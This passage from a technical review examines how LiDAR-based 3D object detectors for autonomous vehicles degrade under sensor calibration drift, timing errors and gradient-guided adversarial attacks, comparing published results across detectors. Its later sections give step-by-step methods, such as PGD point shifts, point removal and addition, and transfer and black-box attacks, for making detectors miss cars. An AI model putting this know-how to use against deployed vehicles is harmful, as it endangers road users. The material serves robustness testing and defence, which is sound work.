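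A yaw error of 0.5° reaches the 32 cm limit for a car at 36 m and the roughly 20 cm limit for a pedestrian at 23 m. A perfect detector can tolerate a yaw error of 0.36° for a car at 50 m, but only 0.18° at 100 m.

nuScenes scores the same box differently. As Kårefjärds, Wozniak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection*, explain, it compares the centres of the boxes on the ground plane and averages the AP over four distance limits: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A shift of 44 cm passes all four. The difference is even greater for pitch. Raising a car 1.5 m high by 44 cm reduces its IoU to 0.55, but a comparison on the ground plane ignores height altogether.

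nuScenes also has a combined score, NDS, which does register some of the sideways shift. Half of it comes from mAP and half from five kinds of error in the matched boxes, including their distance from the true position. If misalignment adds 20 cm to the average position error, NDS falls by 2 points out of 100. So a tester who wants to know whether a car will appear in the right lane should report the position error in centimetres as well as the overall score.

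### Which sensor has moved

The software stores each sensor's pose relative to the vehicle and combines these poses to relate the sensors to each other. When a part moves, the resulting errors depend on which part it is.

If the LiDAR's bracket bends, the LiDAR-to-vehicle and LiDAR-to-camera transforms are both wrong, so objects appear in the wrong place and the software pairs their points with the wrong pixels. If a camera's bracket bends, the point cloud is still correct, but the pairing is wrong. If both sensors sit on a roof rack and the whole rack turns, the pairing stays correct, but every object appears in the wrong direction.

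*FlowCalib* illustrates the danger with a car about 100 m ahead on a highway. A yaw error can make that car appear in the neighbouring lane, or make a car in the neighbouring lane appear in front of the autonomous vehicle, which may then brake for no reason. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, a 1° error makes a car 100 m ahead in the middle of its lane appear on the lane marking.

A vehicle with several LiDARs usually merges their points into one cloud. If one sensor is off by 0.5° relative to another, the back of a car at 50 m appears twice, with the copies 44 cm apart, and a 1.8 m wide car looks 2.2 m wide. Because this error changes the car's shape in the merged cloud, a tester should model it by applying the transform to only one sensor's points, before the merge.

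### Constant offsets, drift and vibration

The angles in the rigid transform may also change over time. A simple model for one of them is

θ(t) = θ₀ + d(t) + A · sin(2πft)

where θ₀ is a constant error left by the original calibration, d(t) a slow drift, and the last term a vibration with amplitude A and frequency f. Dash, Battrawy and colleagues (2026), in *LiREC-Net*, name vibration, temperature changes, minor impacts and routine maintenance as reasons why a correct calibration becomes wrong. An impact or a repair would change θ₀ suddenly, while temperature would act through d(t).

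A constant offset and a slow drift look the same in a single sweep, and neither averages out over the next ten. When a vehicle approaches a parked car at 30 m/s, a yaw error of 0.5° makes the parked car appear to move sideways at 26 cm/s.

Vibration of the LiDAR's mount shifts a car's points together. A car 20 m away spans about 5° of azimuth, which a LiDAR turning ten times a second crosses in 1.4 milliseconds. If the mount shakes 20 or 30 times a second, its angle hardly changes in that time, so all the car's points shift by nearly the same angle and the car keeps its shape. The shift is different for the next car in the same sweep, and for the same car in the next sweep.

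Even a small vibration in the sensor mount can disturb a speed estimate. A vibration with an amplitude of 0.1° shifts the measured position of a car 50 m away by up to 9 cm to either side. If the mount swings from one extreme to the other between two sweeps, the car appears to move 17 cm in a tenth of a second, a sideways speed of 1.7 m/s. The trajectory predictor that Pham and colleagues tested handled intermittent position errors worse than constant ones. To include vibration, a tester can keep one fixed rotation for the whole drive and add a new small rotation for each sweep or slice of a sweep.

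### Timing errors

If two clocks on a moving vehicle disagree, the resulting displacement is the vehicle's speed times the time offset. An offset of 10 milliseconds at 30 m/s gives 30 cm. If the vehicle is also turning at 25° per second, the same offset adds a rotation of 0.25°, which shifts a point 50 m away by 22 cm.

Whether this displacement appears depends on which clocks disagree. If all the LiDAR timestamps are 10 milliseconds late compared with the vehicle's trajectory, motion compensation within the sweep is almost unaffected, because it uses only the vehicle's movement between moments of the sweep. At a constant speed and turning rate, that movement is the same 10 milliseconds later. Even when the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the error across a 100-millisecond sweep is only about 8 mm. But software that places the sweep on a map will use a vehicle position that is 30 cm off.

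A timing offset between LiDAR and camera misaligns moving objects even when the vehicle is standing still. A car crossing the road at 15 m/s moves 15 cm in 10 milliseconds, so some of its LiDAR points land on image pixels beside it. No single rigid transform can reproduce this error, because the parked cars in the same scene have not moved. A realistic test has to shift each object according to its own velocity, or pair each sweep with an image from a slightly different time.

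Camera and LiDAR data are mismatched in time even with perfect clocks, because a camera exposes an image in an instant and a LiDAR sweep takes much longer. Xia and colleagues pair each image with 100 milliseconds of LiDAR data centred on the image's timestamp. The earliest and latest points are therefore captured 50 milliseconds before and after the image, and a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time. Motion compensation has to correct for this movement.

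If the estimated motion itself is wrong, the displacement grows with the time between the measurement and the common instant t₀:

Δp = (t − t₀) · (Δv + Δω × p)

Here Δv is the error in the estimated velocity and Δω is the error in the turning rate. A turning-rate error of 1° per second builds up to 0.1° over a sweep, which is 9 cm at 50 m. The points on most objects shift by almost the same amount, because the beam crosses each object quickly. But an object at that distance that straddles the start and end of the sweep appears as two parts, displaced from each other by 9 cm.

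Faulty motion compensation can severely reduce detection accuracy, judging by results in *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) for the nuScenes version of Dong and colleagues' corruption suite. Under a corruption labelled "Compensation", presumably this fault, the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint fell from 59.3 to 11.0 mAP. BEVFusion, which also uses cameras, fell from 68.5 to 27.6, and the paper's own fusion detector from 74.9 to 51.0. Gaussian noise on the LiDAR points lowered CenterPoint only to 45.8.

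One likely reason is that detectors for nuScenes usually merge about ten sweeps, so errors in the vehicle's estimated motion smear every object. But the comparison does not include the size of the motion error, so a tester cannot use it to predict the effect of a 10-millisecond clock error.

### Choosing realistic magnitudes

Researchers who train networks to calibrate sensors simulate the largest errors in the literature. Dash and colleagues train their networks to align a LiDAR with an ordinary camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames. They misalign the LiDAR artificially in five stages, drawing errors uniformly from ranges with maximums of 20° and 150 cm, 10° and 100 cm, 5° and 50 cm, 2° and 20 cm, and 1° and 10 cm. One network corrects the largest errors and passes the result to the next.

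Dash and colleagues chose these ranges to allow a fair comparison with earlier networks, not to match faults on the road. A 20° error shifts the apparent position of a car 50 m away by 17 m. An error that large may be a sensible starting point for calibrating a newly installed sensor, but it's a poor model of drift in use.

The errors that remain after correction are more useful for choosing a small test level. On KITTI, LiREC-Net leaves an average error of 1.8 cm and 0.11° between the LiDAR and the ordinary camera. An error of 0.11° shifts a point 50 m away by about 10 cm. The four earlier networks in the comparison leave between 0.05° and 0.41°. These figures are averages, so some scenes have larger errors, and they are measured against the dataset's own calibration, which is also imperfect.

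Narayanan and colleagues describe a drift of 0.5° as realistic and commonly observed in deployed vehicles, citing Levinson and Thrun's 2013 paper on the automatic online calibration of cameras and lasers. For a wider range of 0.5° to 2°, they also cite a 2019 paper by Hughes and colleagues on the thermal calibration of cameras. Neither is an obvious source for how far LiDARs drift on today's vehicles, since the first is about a calibration method and the second is about cameras rather than LiDAR mounts. The 0.5° figure is plausible, but a tester should treat it as an assumption until measurements from comparable vehicles support it.

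Xia and colleagues also call their range of errors realistic. They rotate the LiDAR by up to 1° about each axis and mention vibration, impacts and heat, but cite no measured drift. *FlowCalib* uses errors from 0.5° to 5°, following Dong and colleagues, and treats errors of up to 0.4° as aligned. An error of 0.4° shifts the apparent position of a car 50 m away by 35 cm, which is enough to fail KITTI's threshold.

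The table converts these angles into the sideways shift that each would cause at 50 m if it were a yaw error.

| Source | What the angle represents | Angle | Shift at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Average error left after calibration on KITTI | 0.11° | 10 cm |
| *FlowCalib* | Largest error counted as aligned | 0.4° | 35 cm |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Drift described as realistic | 0.5° | 44 cm |
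| Xia and colleagues | Largest error in the long-range test | 1° | 87 cm |
| *FlowCalib* | Largest injected error | 5° | 4.4 m |
| Dash and colleagues | Largest training error | 20° | 17 m |

The best way to set the test's range of errors would be to recalibrate each vehicle in the fleet regularly, record how far the six values have changed, and use the distribution of those changes. Without such records, a tester can work back from the error that the driving task tolerates. The largest acceptable angle in radians is the acceptable shift divided by the distance to the object. For cars at 50 m under KITTI's rule, this gives 0.36°, so testing at 0.1°, 0.2°, 0.4° and 0.8° would show where detection begins to fail.

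Angular calibration error should be modelled in smaller steps for a truck that has to detect objects at much longer range. Xia and colleagues consider ranges up to 450 m, and at 450 m an error of 5 milliradians (0.29°) shifts a point by 2.25 m.

A rotation error drawn uniformly between −1° and 1° has an average size of 0.5°, so a "±1°" test of this kind is milder than one that always applies 1°. But a test that applies 1° to roll, pitch and yaw together produces a total rotation of about 1.7°. Test reports should therefore give the distribution and the axes along with the maximum.

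### Effects of a misaligned camera

Narayanan and colleagues tested the 0.5° level on nuScenes by changing the assumed camera poses without moving the LiDAR points. They compared two versions of their detector, one with a module that learns to align the camera and LiDAR features. The table gives the NDS.

| Version | No error | 0.5° and 5 cm | 1° and 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without alignment module | 73.2 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
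| With alignment module | 74.8 | 73.4 | 71.6 |

At the level described as realistic, the loss is 2.4 points without the module and 1.4 with it. In another test, which went up to 2.0°, the gap between the two versions widened from 1.6 to 6.5 points and the module reduced the loss by 52%. These figures imply losses of about 9.4 points without the module and 4.5 with it. The paper describes this test as rotation only, but its results at 0.5° match those in the table, which include 5 cm of translation. Either the translation had no measurable effect or both descriptions refer to the same experiment.

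At 2.0°, the camera may no longer have been helping the unprotected version. Without its cameras, the complete detector kept 87.9% of its NDS, also a loss of about 9.4 points. The comparison is rough because the complete detector has extra modules and its training included missing sensors.

These results don't show how a LiDAR misaligned by 0.5° would affect detection, because the points stayed in the right place. The detector could still locate objects correctly even when it paired points with the wrong pixels. Narayanan and colleagues also credit the module with correcting synchronisation errors, but their evidence is a smaller position error on normal data, not a test with shifted timestamps.

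Kårefjärds and colleagues ran an earlier version of this experiment in 2023. They trained a nuScenes detector with eight different fusion steps, the part of the network that merges camera and LiDAR features. They then added random errors to the camera transforms, either translations in all three directions or rotations about all three axes. The baseline fusion step scored 57.2 mAP without errors. Its score fell to 56.2 with translation errors of up to 10 cm and 49.2 with up to 100 cm. With rotation errors, it fell to 54.5 at up to 1° and 46.4 at up to 3°.

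A misaligned camera still seemed better than none in these tests. PointPillars, which uses only LiDAR, scored 39.7, well below the baseline's score at 3°. But PointPillars is a different network, so the camera may not account for the whole gap.

Small differences in these results mean little. The version that concatenates the features lost 0.01 points with a 10 cm error and 0.8 points with a 1° error, but 7.9 points with both. Another version, trained with some noise, did slightly better with a 10 cm error than without one. The experiment shows that losses become large at several degrees or around a metre, but it can't establish that one fusion step tolerates a 0.5° error better than another.

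### Rotation or translation?

Rotation errors should matter more than translation errors for distant objects. Narayanan and colleagues combined a 0.5° rotation with a 5 cm translation. The two shift a point equally at 5.7 m, but at 50 m the rotation shifts it by 44 cm and the translation still by only 5 cm.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoUniPR*, tested rotation and translation errors separately, but for place recognition rather than object detection. Their system uses a camera image to search for a LiDAR scan from the same place, or the reverse. It first projects each scan into the camera's view, so it depends directly on the transform between the sensors. A result counts as correct if the best match lies within 10 m of the true location. Kim and colleagues changed the camera transform only at test time and drew each error at random from a range.

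The table shows the percentage of camera images for which the best match was correct.

| Error range | KITTI sequence 00 | KITTI-360 sequence 0003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 88.4 |
| ±1° | 96.3 | 84.7 |
| ±2° | 93.8 | 79.5 |
| ±5° | 78.1 | 59.2 |
| ±5 cm | 97.6 | 87.6 |
| ±10 cm | 97.3 | 85.7 |
| ±20 cm | 96.3 | 82.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that translation error is consistently less harmful than rotation error. Their table shows a large drop at ±5°, but it doesn't support "consistently". On KITTI, ±20 cm was as harmful as ±1°, and on KITTI-360 it was more harmful. Rotation looks worse mainly because its range extends to 5°, while translation stops at 20 cm.

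Rotation and translation errors have no fixed equivalence, because the displacement caused by a rotation grows with distance. A 1° rotation moves a point 11.5 m away by about 20 cm, as much as a 20 cm sideways shift does. Translation has more effect than rotation on objects nearer than this, and less on objects farther away, so tests on narrow streets with buildings close to the road would make translation look worse than tests on an open highway would. To compare the two errors fairly, a tester should choose magnitudes that produce the same displacement at the distance of interest, or report results by distance.

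### When the labels rotate with the points

A test can hide a LiDAR-to-vehicle calibration error if it rotates the labelled boxes along with the point cloud. Training software often rotates both to create more varied examples. If a tester uses the same function to simulate a misaligned sensor, the detector finds the rotated car, the evaluator compares it with the rotated label, and AP barely changes.

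For a detector f that responds to a small yaw rotation simply by rotating its boxes,

f(Rₑ · p) ≈ Rₑ · f(p)

The evaluator can compare these boxes with rotated labels or with the original ones. In the example of the car at 50 m with a yaw error of 0.5°, a perfect box has an IoU of 1 with the rotated label and 0.61 with the original. Only the second IoU reflects the 44 cm error in the car's estimated position. The labels should stay fixed in the vehicle's coordinates, because the other car doesn't move when the sensor's bracket bends.

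Running both comparisons can still be useful. The result with rotated labels shows whether the network copes with the changed input. It usually will for a yaw error, but a pitch error makes the road seem to slope, which may confuse a detector that expects cars at a certain height. The additional performance loss with fixed labels comes from correctly shaped boxes in the wrong place, and a LiDAR-only network has little chance of preventing it.

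This distinction probably explains a result in *FlowCalib*, which tested four fusion detectors from the nuScenes leaderboard with a LiDAR rotated by 3°, and then with a camera rotated by 3° the other way. The error between the sensors was the same in both tests, but performance fell sharply only when the LiDAR was rotated. The paper attributes this to the LiDAR's role as the main source of information about an object's position.

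A more specific reason may lie in the scoring. In both tests the points land on the same wrong pixels, and the detector receives nearly the same scene, apart from a 3° rotation of the whole. But when the LiDAR turns, the predicted boxes turn with it. A 3° turn displaces a box by more than 50 cm at 10 m, which exceeds the strictest nuScenes limit, and by more than the 2 m limit at 40 m. If the labels stayed fixed, most of the extra loss could come from this displacement rather than from poorer recognition.

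The loss is greater still at long range. Xia and colleagues tested SpotNet, a detector that combines a camera image with LiDAR distances, with the LiDAR points rotated by up to 1° relative to the camera. For vehicles 300 to 400 m away, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.734 to 0.250. A detection needed an IoU of only 0.1 to count as correct, but the box for a 1.8 m wide car falls below even that if it shifts sideways by about 1.5 m. At 350 m, a rotation error of 0.24° is enough to cause that shift.

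Xia and colleagues attribute the fall to LiDAR points landing on the image background, but their test can't distinguish this from the effect of misplaced boxes. When they trained SpotNet on misaligned data, it scored 0.718 under the same errors, so it could evidently recover the correct direction from the image, since the camera still pointed the right way.

The choice of score can also hide the error. In a second test on the Waymo dataset, Xia and colleagues allowed errors of up to 5° but evaluated SpotNet's 2D boxes in the camera image. F1 fell only from 0.693 to 0.640. The objects were closer in this dataset, and a box in the image can be correct even when the LiDAR puts the car in the wrong lane.

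Fixed labels don't reveal an error that was already in the recording. Annotators usually draw boxes around the LiDAR points, so if the recording vehicle's LiDAR was misaligned by 0.5°, the labels are misaligned by the same amount and a detector can match them perfectly. Errors between sensors can also go unnoticed. Xia and colleagues found many misaligned examples in test data they had curated by hand and assumed to be well calibrated. If a test adds a 0.5° error to such a recording, the total error may be larger or smaller than 0.5°.

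The stage at which the tester adds the error also matters. Detectors often merge half a second of sweeps, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 15 m. A real yaw error of 0.5° shifts a parked car sideways by an amount that grows with its distance from the sensor. Over those 15 m the shift changes by 13 cm, which blurs the car in the merged cloud. Rotating the cloud after the merge shifts the car without blurring it. A realistic test has to rotate each sweep in the sensor's own coordinates, before the software compensates for motion and merges the sweeps.

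## Computing a gradient-guided attack on point coordinates

Unlike range noise and calibration errors, a gradient-guided attack depends on which detector the car runs. The attacker uses the detector network's derivatives to work out which way to move each point to make the output worse. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers first developed for images.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

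The attacker starts by choosing a loss L, a number that rises as the detector's output gets worse. This can be the detector's training loss, which combines errors in the class scores with errors in the position, size and heading of the boxes. Raising it can cause missed cars, displaced boxes or false detections. To hide one car, the attacker would choose a loss that rises as that car's confidence score falls.

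In training, software computes how L changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how L changes with the x, y and z of each point. For a point pᵢ, the three derivatives form a vector gᵢ, the direction in which a small shift raises the loss fastest. The point takes a step of length α in that direction. If it ends up further than the budget ε from its original position oᵢ, the attacker pulls it back to distance ε:

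q = pᵢ + α · gᵢ / |gᵢ|

new pᵢ = q if |q − oᵢ| ≤ ε, otherwise oᵢ + ε · (q − oᵢ) / |q − oᵢ|

The derivatives change once the points have moved, so the attacker computes them again and repeats the step.

In this example, an attack moves two points on the back of a car, seen from above, in steps of 2 cm, with a limit of 5 cm on each point's total shift. The gradient of the loss is (3, 4) per metre at point A and (0, −0.5) per metre at point B, so the first step moves A by (1.2, 1.6) cm and B by (0, −2) cm. If the directions stay the same, each point has moved 6 cm after three steps, and the projection shortens both shifts to 5 cm. A's shift goes from (3.6, 4.8) cm to (3, 4) cm. To a first approximation, A's shift raises the loss by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and B's raises it by 0.025, a tenth as much, although both points move the full 5 cm.

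In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) take 40 steps of ε/30, where ε is the limit on how far a point can move. This is enough for a point to reach the limit and then move along it. As printed, their formula divides each point's gradient by the length of the gradient for the whole cloud. With 100,000 equally influential points and a limit of 10 cm, each step would move a point by only 0.01 mm. Anyone repeating the experiment should normalise the gradient for each point separately, or at least check how far the points move.

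They also compare PGD with two simpler methods. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step. Its iterative form with momentum, MI-FGM, carries over part of the previous direction so that the points don't zigzag. PGD adds a random start. In *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025), each coordinate begins with a random shift between −ε and ε. Before any projection, a point's combined shift across its three coordinates has a root-mean-square length of ε, so the random start uses most of the budget and the gradient steps mainly change the directions.

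### What each budget permits

A limit on the largest shift lets every point in the cloud move by up to ε, including points on the road and on buildings. This limit resembles the tolerance on a sensor's data sheet, but an attack can move all the points by the full ε at once.

A limit on the total squared shift lets the attacker concentrate the movement in a few points. In the two-point example, both points moved 5 cm, for a total squared shift of 50 cm². If that total is the only limit, the attacker does best by moving A 7.0 cm and B 0.7 cm, which raises the loss by 0.36 instead of 0.28. Much larger shifts are possible in a large cloud, where the total equivalent to moving 10,000 points by 1 cm each would let a single point move 1 metre.

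Chamfer distance compares two clouds without tracking which point moved where:

CD = average distance from each original point to the nearest altered point + average distance from each altered point to the nearest original point

A low Chamfer distance doesn't mean that every shift was small, so this limit allows changes that the other two would forbid. If points lie 10 cm apart along a wall, sliding all of them 10 cm along the wall barely changes the distance, since each lands where its neighbour was. Averaging also hides isolated changes, so adding one point 10 m from any surface to a cloud of 100,000 raises the distance by only about 0.1 mm.

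Some papers, including the one by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, square the distances before averaging them, so Chamfer distances from different papers may not be comparable. With their formula, moving every point 3 cm gives a Chamfer distance of at most 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018. They report 0.00182 for a 3 cm budget, so nearly every point must have moved about as far as the budget allowed.

### Moving, removing and adding points

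Zhang and colleagues choose which points to remove by computing the length of gᵢ for every point. They delete the points with the highest values over ten rounds, recomputing the gradients between rounds. The length is only a proxy for the effect of deleting a point, because it measures the effect of a small shift.

The attacker uses the same scores to add points, copying the highest-scoring points and then moving only the copies by gradient steps. Starting from these copies avoids searching the whole scene for good positions.

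The effect of adding or removing a few points also depends on the task. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) tested attacks on Cylinder3D, a segmentation network, which classifies each point instead of drawing boxes. Moving points greatly reduced the IoU for cars, but adding or removing them did not reduce it. A few altered points have little effect on a car's segmentation score because they are a small share of its points, whereas in detection they can shift the whole box enough to bring its IoU below the 0.7 threshold.

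### How voxels and range images block the gradient

PGD relies on small movements causing small, predictable changes in the output. This fails when a point crosses into the next voxel and the network receives features at a different location. The gradient doesn't account for that jump because it is computed with each point's voxel held fixed.

Many voxel detectors also represent a voxel by the average position of its points. If a voxel contains four points, each receives a quarter of the voxel's gradient, so the attack pushes all four in the same direction and can't change their positions relative to each other.

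Zhang and colleagues measured both effects on SECOND, a detector with voxels 5 cm wide and 10 cm high. Under a PGD attack with a 10 cm budget, SECOND retained 98.6% of its original mAP when points were kept in their original voxels. When they assigned the moved points to voxels again, as a real detector would, it retained 93.8%. At 7 cm, the attack raised mAP to 103.2% of the original.

Zhang and colleagues then reversed the sign of every step. This should have helped the detector, but mAP with 10 cm voxels fell to 70.8%. Reversal no longer helped the attack when voxels were 16 or 20 cm wide. The gradient evidently did not capture the effect of points changing voxels. The main tests on voxel detectors used the reversed attack, but a direction found by trying both signs is unlikely to be the most damaging one.

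A range image can remove small sideways shifts. An image with 1,024 columns covers 0.35° per column, or about 31 cm at a distance of 50 m. A point that moves 5 cm sideways usually stays in its column, and its range changes by only 0.025 mm. When two points fall into the same pixel, software usually keeps the nearer one, so the other has no gradient.

### Results for eight detectors

Zhang and colleagues attacked eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo, another public collection of driving recordings. The maximum shift ranged from 0.5 to 10 cm. The table shows KITTI results for the strongest settings for moving and removing points, and for adding 164 points that could move up to 30 cm from their starting positions. All figures except the mAP without attack are percentages of that mAP.

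| Detector | Input | mAP without attack | Points moved up to 10 cm | 2% of points removed | 164 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 69.6 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 85.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | Voxels | 74.4 | 80.2 | 64.8 | 91.5 |
| PDV | Voxels | 75.9 | 61.6 | 48.1 | 64.1 |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 74.9 | 75.1 | 64.5 | 92.6 |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 67.2 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 89.8 |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 71.0 | 49.8 | 63.2 | 90.6 |
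| 3DSSD | Points | 71.5 | 19.1 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| PointRCNN | Points | 72.6 | 14.4 | 68.5 | 72.9 |

The text of the paper gives 72.82% for PointPillars, a misprint for 7.28%, since its mAP fell from 67.22 to 4.89.

On average, the detectors kept 47% of their mAP after points were moved, 63% after points were removed and 82% after points were added. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moving points is the strongest attack, but the budgets are hard to compare because moving affects every point, while removal affects 2% and addition increases the count by less than 1%. For four of the eight detectors, all voxel-based, removing 2% of points reduced mAP more than moving every point by up to 10 cm. PDV was especially sensitive to added and removed points, probably because it uses the number of points in a box to set its confidence.

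Small perturbation budgets affected SECOND much less than PointPillars. SECOND kept 95% of its mAP at 3 cm and 92% at 5 cm, while PointPillars kept only 33% at 5 cm. A 5 cm budget is within the range accuracy that Pham and colleagues found for the KITTI sensor.

Zhang and colleagues traced this weakness to how PointPillars encodes each point. Besides the point's coordinates and brightness, the network receives its offsets from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the pillar's points. With neither offset, the detector kept 64% of its mAP at 10 cm. It kept 25% with only the offset from the average, 12% with only the offset from the centre, and 7% with both. Changing the pillar width made little difference.

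A plausible reason is scale. In a pillar 16 cm wide, a point lies at most 8 cm from the centre along each horizontal axis, so a 5 cm shift is more than half the largest possible offset. The same shift changes an absolute coordinate of 30 m by less than 0.2%.

### Attacks computed on another model

An attack that doesn't use the target model's gradients can show whether the target is robust or its gradients are misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested this with transfer attacks, computing point shifts on one model and applying them to another. SECOND retained 49.8% of its mAP under shifts computed on PointRCNN and 48.1% under shifts computed on a segmentation network, compared with 70.8% under shifts computed on SECOND itself. Voxel R-CNN and Part-A² also lost more mAP under these transfer attacks than under shifts computed from their own gradients.

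The table's figures for moved points therefore overstate the robustness of these detectors. Under the paper's most damaging moved-point attack on each detector, the four pure voxel detectors keep between 42% and 49% of their mAP, while the two point-based detectors keep 14% and 19%. The voxel detectors still do better, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

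PointPillars shows the opposite pattern. It kept 80% to 95% of its mAP under shifts computed on the other seven detectors with the same 10 cm budget, so the size of the movement can't explain the fall to 7%. That fall required shifts computed for PointPillars itself. The random start also seems to matter, since MI-FGM, which starts from the unaltered cloud, left PointPillars with 40% of its mAP.

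### Voxels or pillars?

*LiDAR-SHIELD*, a testing toolkit by Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), reproduces the contrast between SECOND and PointPillars. With points moved by up to 10 cm, SECOND kept 65% of its mAP on KITTI and PointPillars kept 11%. In scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, the figures were 73% and 3%. Zhang and colleagues also used 40 steps of ε/30, so these results confirm theirs only for this attack method.

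The CARLA result for SECOND also adds no new evidence, because Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote *LiDAR-SHIELD*, had already reported it in 2025. Both papers used 3,000 frames from the same simulated town, and their results at 10 cm are 73.20% and 73.21%. The 2025 experiment is still useful because it tested a range of budgets. SECOND kept 99.9% of its mAP at 0.5 cm, 98.8% at 1 cm, 93.3% at 3 cm, 89.1% at 5 cm and 82.8% at 7 cm.

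An evaluation published in July 2026 reached nearly the opposite conclusion about pillars. It tested four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo against five attacks: two that shift coordinates, one that removes points, one that adds points, and LiDAttack, which adds points without using gradients. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D are high-capacity voxel detectors, and PillarNeSt is a newer pillar design. The table shows the percentage of AP that each detector lost for cars on nuScenes.

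| Detector | Points moved | Points moved, second method | Points removed | Points added | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 32.2 | 0.0 |
| PointPillars | 10.0 | 8.6 | 25.9 | 85.4 | 0.0 |

According to the evaluation, the voxel detectors lost accuracy because they rely on fine local detail, while a pillar hides small shifts by merging everything in a column. The same merging would make added points harmful, since they contaminate the whole column. Moving points hurt detection of pedestrians and cyclists more than detection of cars. CenterPoint lost 86% of its AP for pedestrians and cyclists, and PointPillars lost 24%.

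This explanation is reasonable but conflicts with the earlier measurements. On KITTI, PointPillars lost 93% to moved points and 10% to added ones, almost the reverse of 10% and 85%. The dataset alone can't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found a similar ranking of detectors on Waymo, where PointPillars lost only 9% to moved points in the 2026 evaluation. The budgets and details of the attacks are more likely causes. A random start alone might explain much of the gap for moved points, and the number of added points could explain the rest.

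These results are a poor basis for choosing voxels over pillars until somebody runs both attacks with identical settings. A tester should attack the detector that the vehicle will use, with point shifts computed from that detector's own gradients and with shifts computed on at least one other model.

### Point density and the location of the changes

Studies disagree on whether denser point clouds make detectors more robust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they do. Under the same 10 cm attack, PDV kept 62% of its mAP on KITTI and 84% on the denser Waymo data. In the 2026 evaluation, however, the loss from moved points rose from 65.5% on the sparse nuScenes data to 91.0% on Waymo for CenterPoint, and from 38.9% to 88.5% for FocalFormer3D. The evaluation's conclusion is that density and robustness are largely unrelated.

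Neither comparison isolates the effect of density, because the datasets also differ in their sensors and scoring. nuScenes normally counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to that of the true box, whereas Waymo requires the two boxes to overlap. A displaced box can therefore count as correct on nuScenes but not on Waymo, which would make moved points look more harmful on Waymo. Thinning the Waymo clouds and repeating the attack with the same detector and score would be a better test.

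Within each dataset, objects with more points were usually less vulnerable to attack, but not for every combination of detector and attack. When attacks moved points, cars less than 20 m away were about as vulnerable as those between 35 and 50 m. Most of the additional errors were missed objects rather than false detections. For objects that the detectors still found, heading estimates worsened more than position or size estimates, which could cause errors in trajectory prediction.

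### Attacks on range images

*LiDAR-SHIELD* also attacks three segmentation networks that take range images as input. PGD changes the image values directly, so it doesn't need gradients through the projection from points to pixels. Each pixel has its own gradient, and changing its range value moves the corresponding point along the ray.

The main score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and correct labels, averaged over all classes. On the SemanticKITTI dataset, LENet's score fell from 64.7 to 43.9 when each value could change by up to 0.1, and to 34.7 when the limit was 0.5. It fell to 50.1 when the square root of the total squared change was limited to 3, which is equivalent to changing every pixel of a 64 by 1,024 image by 0.012. When this limit was 6, LENet, CENet and FIDNet each lost between 16 and 18 points.

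These budgets apply to the network's input values and are hard to convert into centimetres. If the values are in metres, a limit of 0.1 means 10 cm, but many networks rescale the range first, and 0.1 could then mean a metre or more. The results show that range images don't protect a network from gradient-guided changes, but they can't be ranked against those of a 10 cm attack on SECOND.

In tests by Gkillas and colleagues, a black-box attack did more damage than a white-box attack, which contradicts their description of white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk. With a limit of 0.3 on the change to each value, the white-box attack, PGD, reduced LENet's mIoU to 38.3. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses only the network's outputs, reduced it to 19.5 with the same limit. PGD may have been weak because it took 40 steps, each 1/40 of the limit, so a value could reach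 its limit only if every step went in the same direction.

### What access each attack assumes

Gradient access requires the network's weights or a service that returns its derivatives. The attack by Zhang and colleagues also uses the annotated boxes to compute the loss. An attacker without annotations could instead use the boxes the detector predicts for the unaltered scene.

| Attack | Access to the target model | Other requirements |
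|---|---|---|
| PGD, and gradient-guided removal or addition | Weights or gradients | Correct boxes, or a substitute for them |
| Transfer attack | None | Gradients of another model |
| LiDAttack | Outputs, with confidence scores | Many trials for each object |
| Square Attack | Outputs | Many trials for each scan |
| Moving an object's outer points inwards | None | Position of the object |

LiDAttack (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates random sets of added points near an object, then keeps and recombines the sets that most disturb the detector's output. It occasionally accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. Chen and colleagues keep the points within 20 cm of the object and report success rates of up to 90%. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a version with 20 points and at most 1,000 trials per object cut SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5, a relative loss of about 25%.

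The July 2026 evaluation found almost no effect from LiDAttack. It describes the attack as producing a universal noise pattern, and the weak result may come from using one such pattern instead of searching separately for each object. The 90% is also a success rate on chosen targets, so it cannot be compared with a loss of mAP. A thousand trials at ten sweeps a second would take 100 seconds and require a different altered cloud in each sweep, so in practice the attacker would need a copy of the detector to run the search beforehand.

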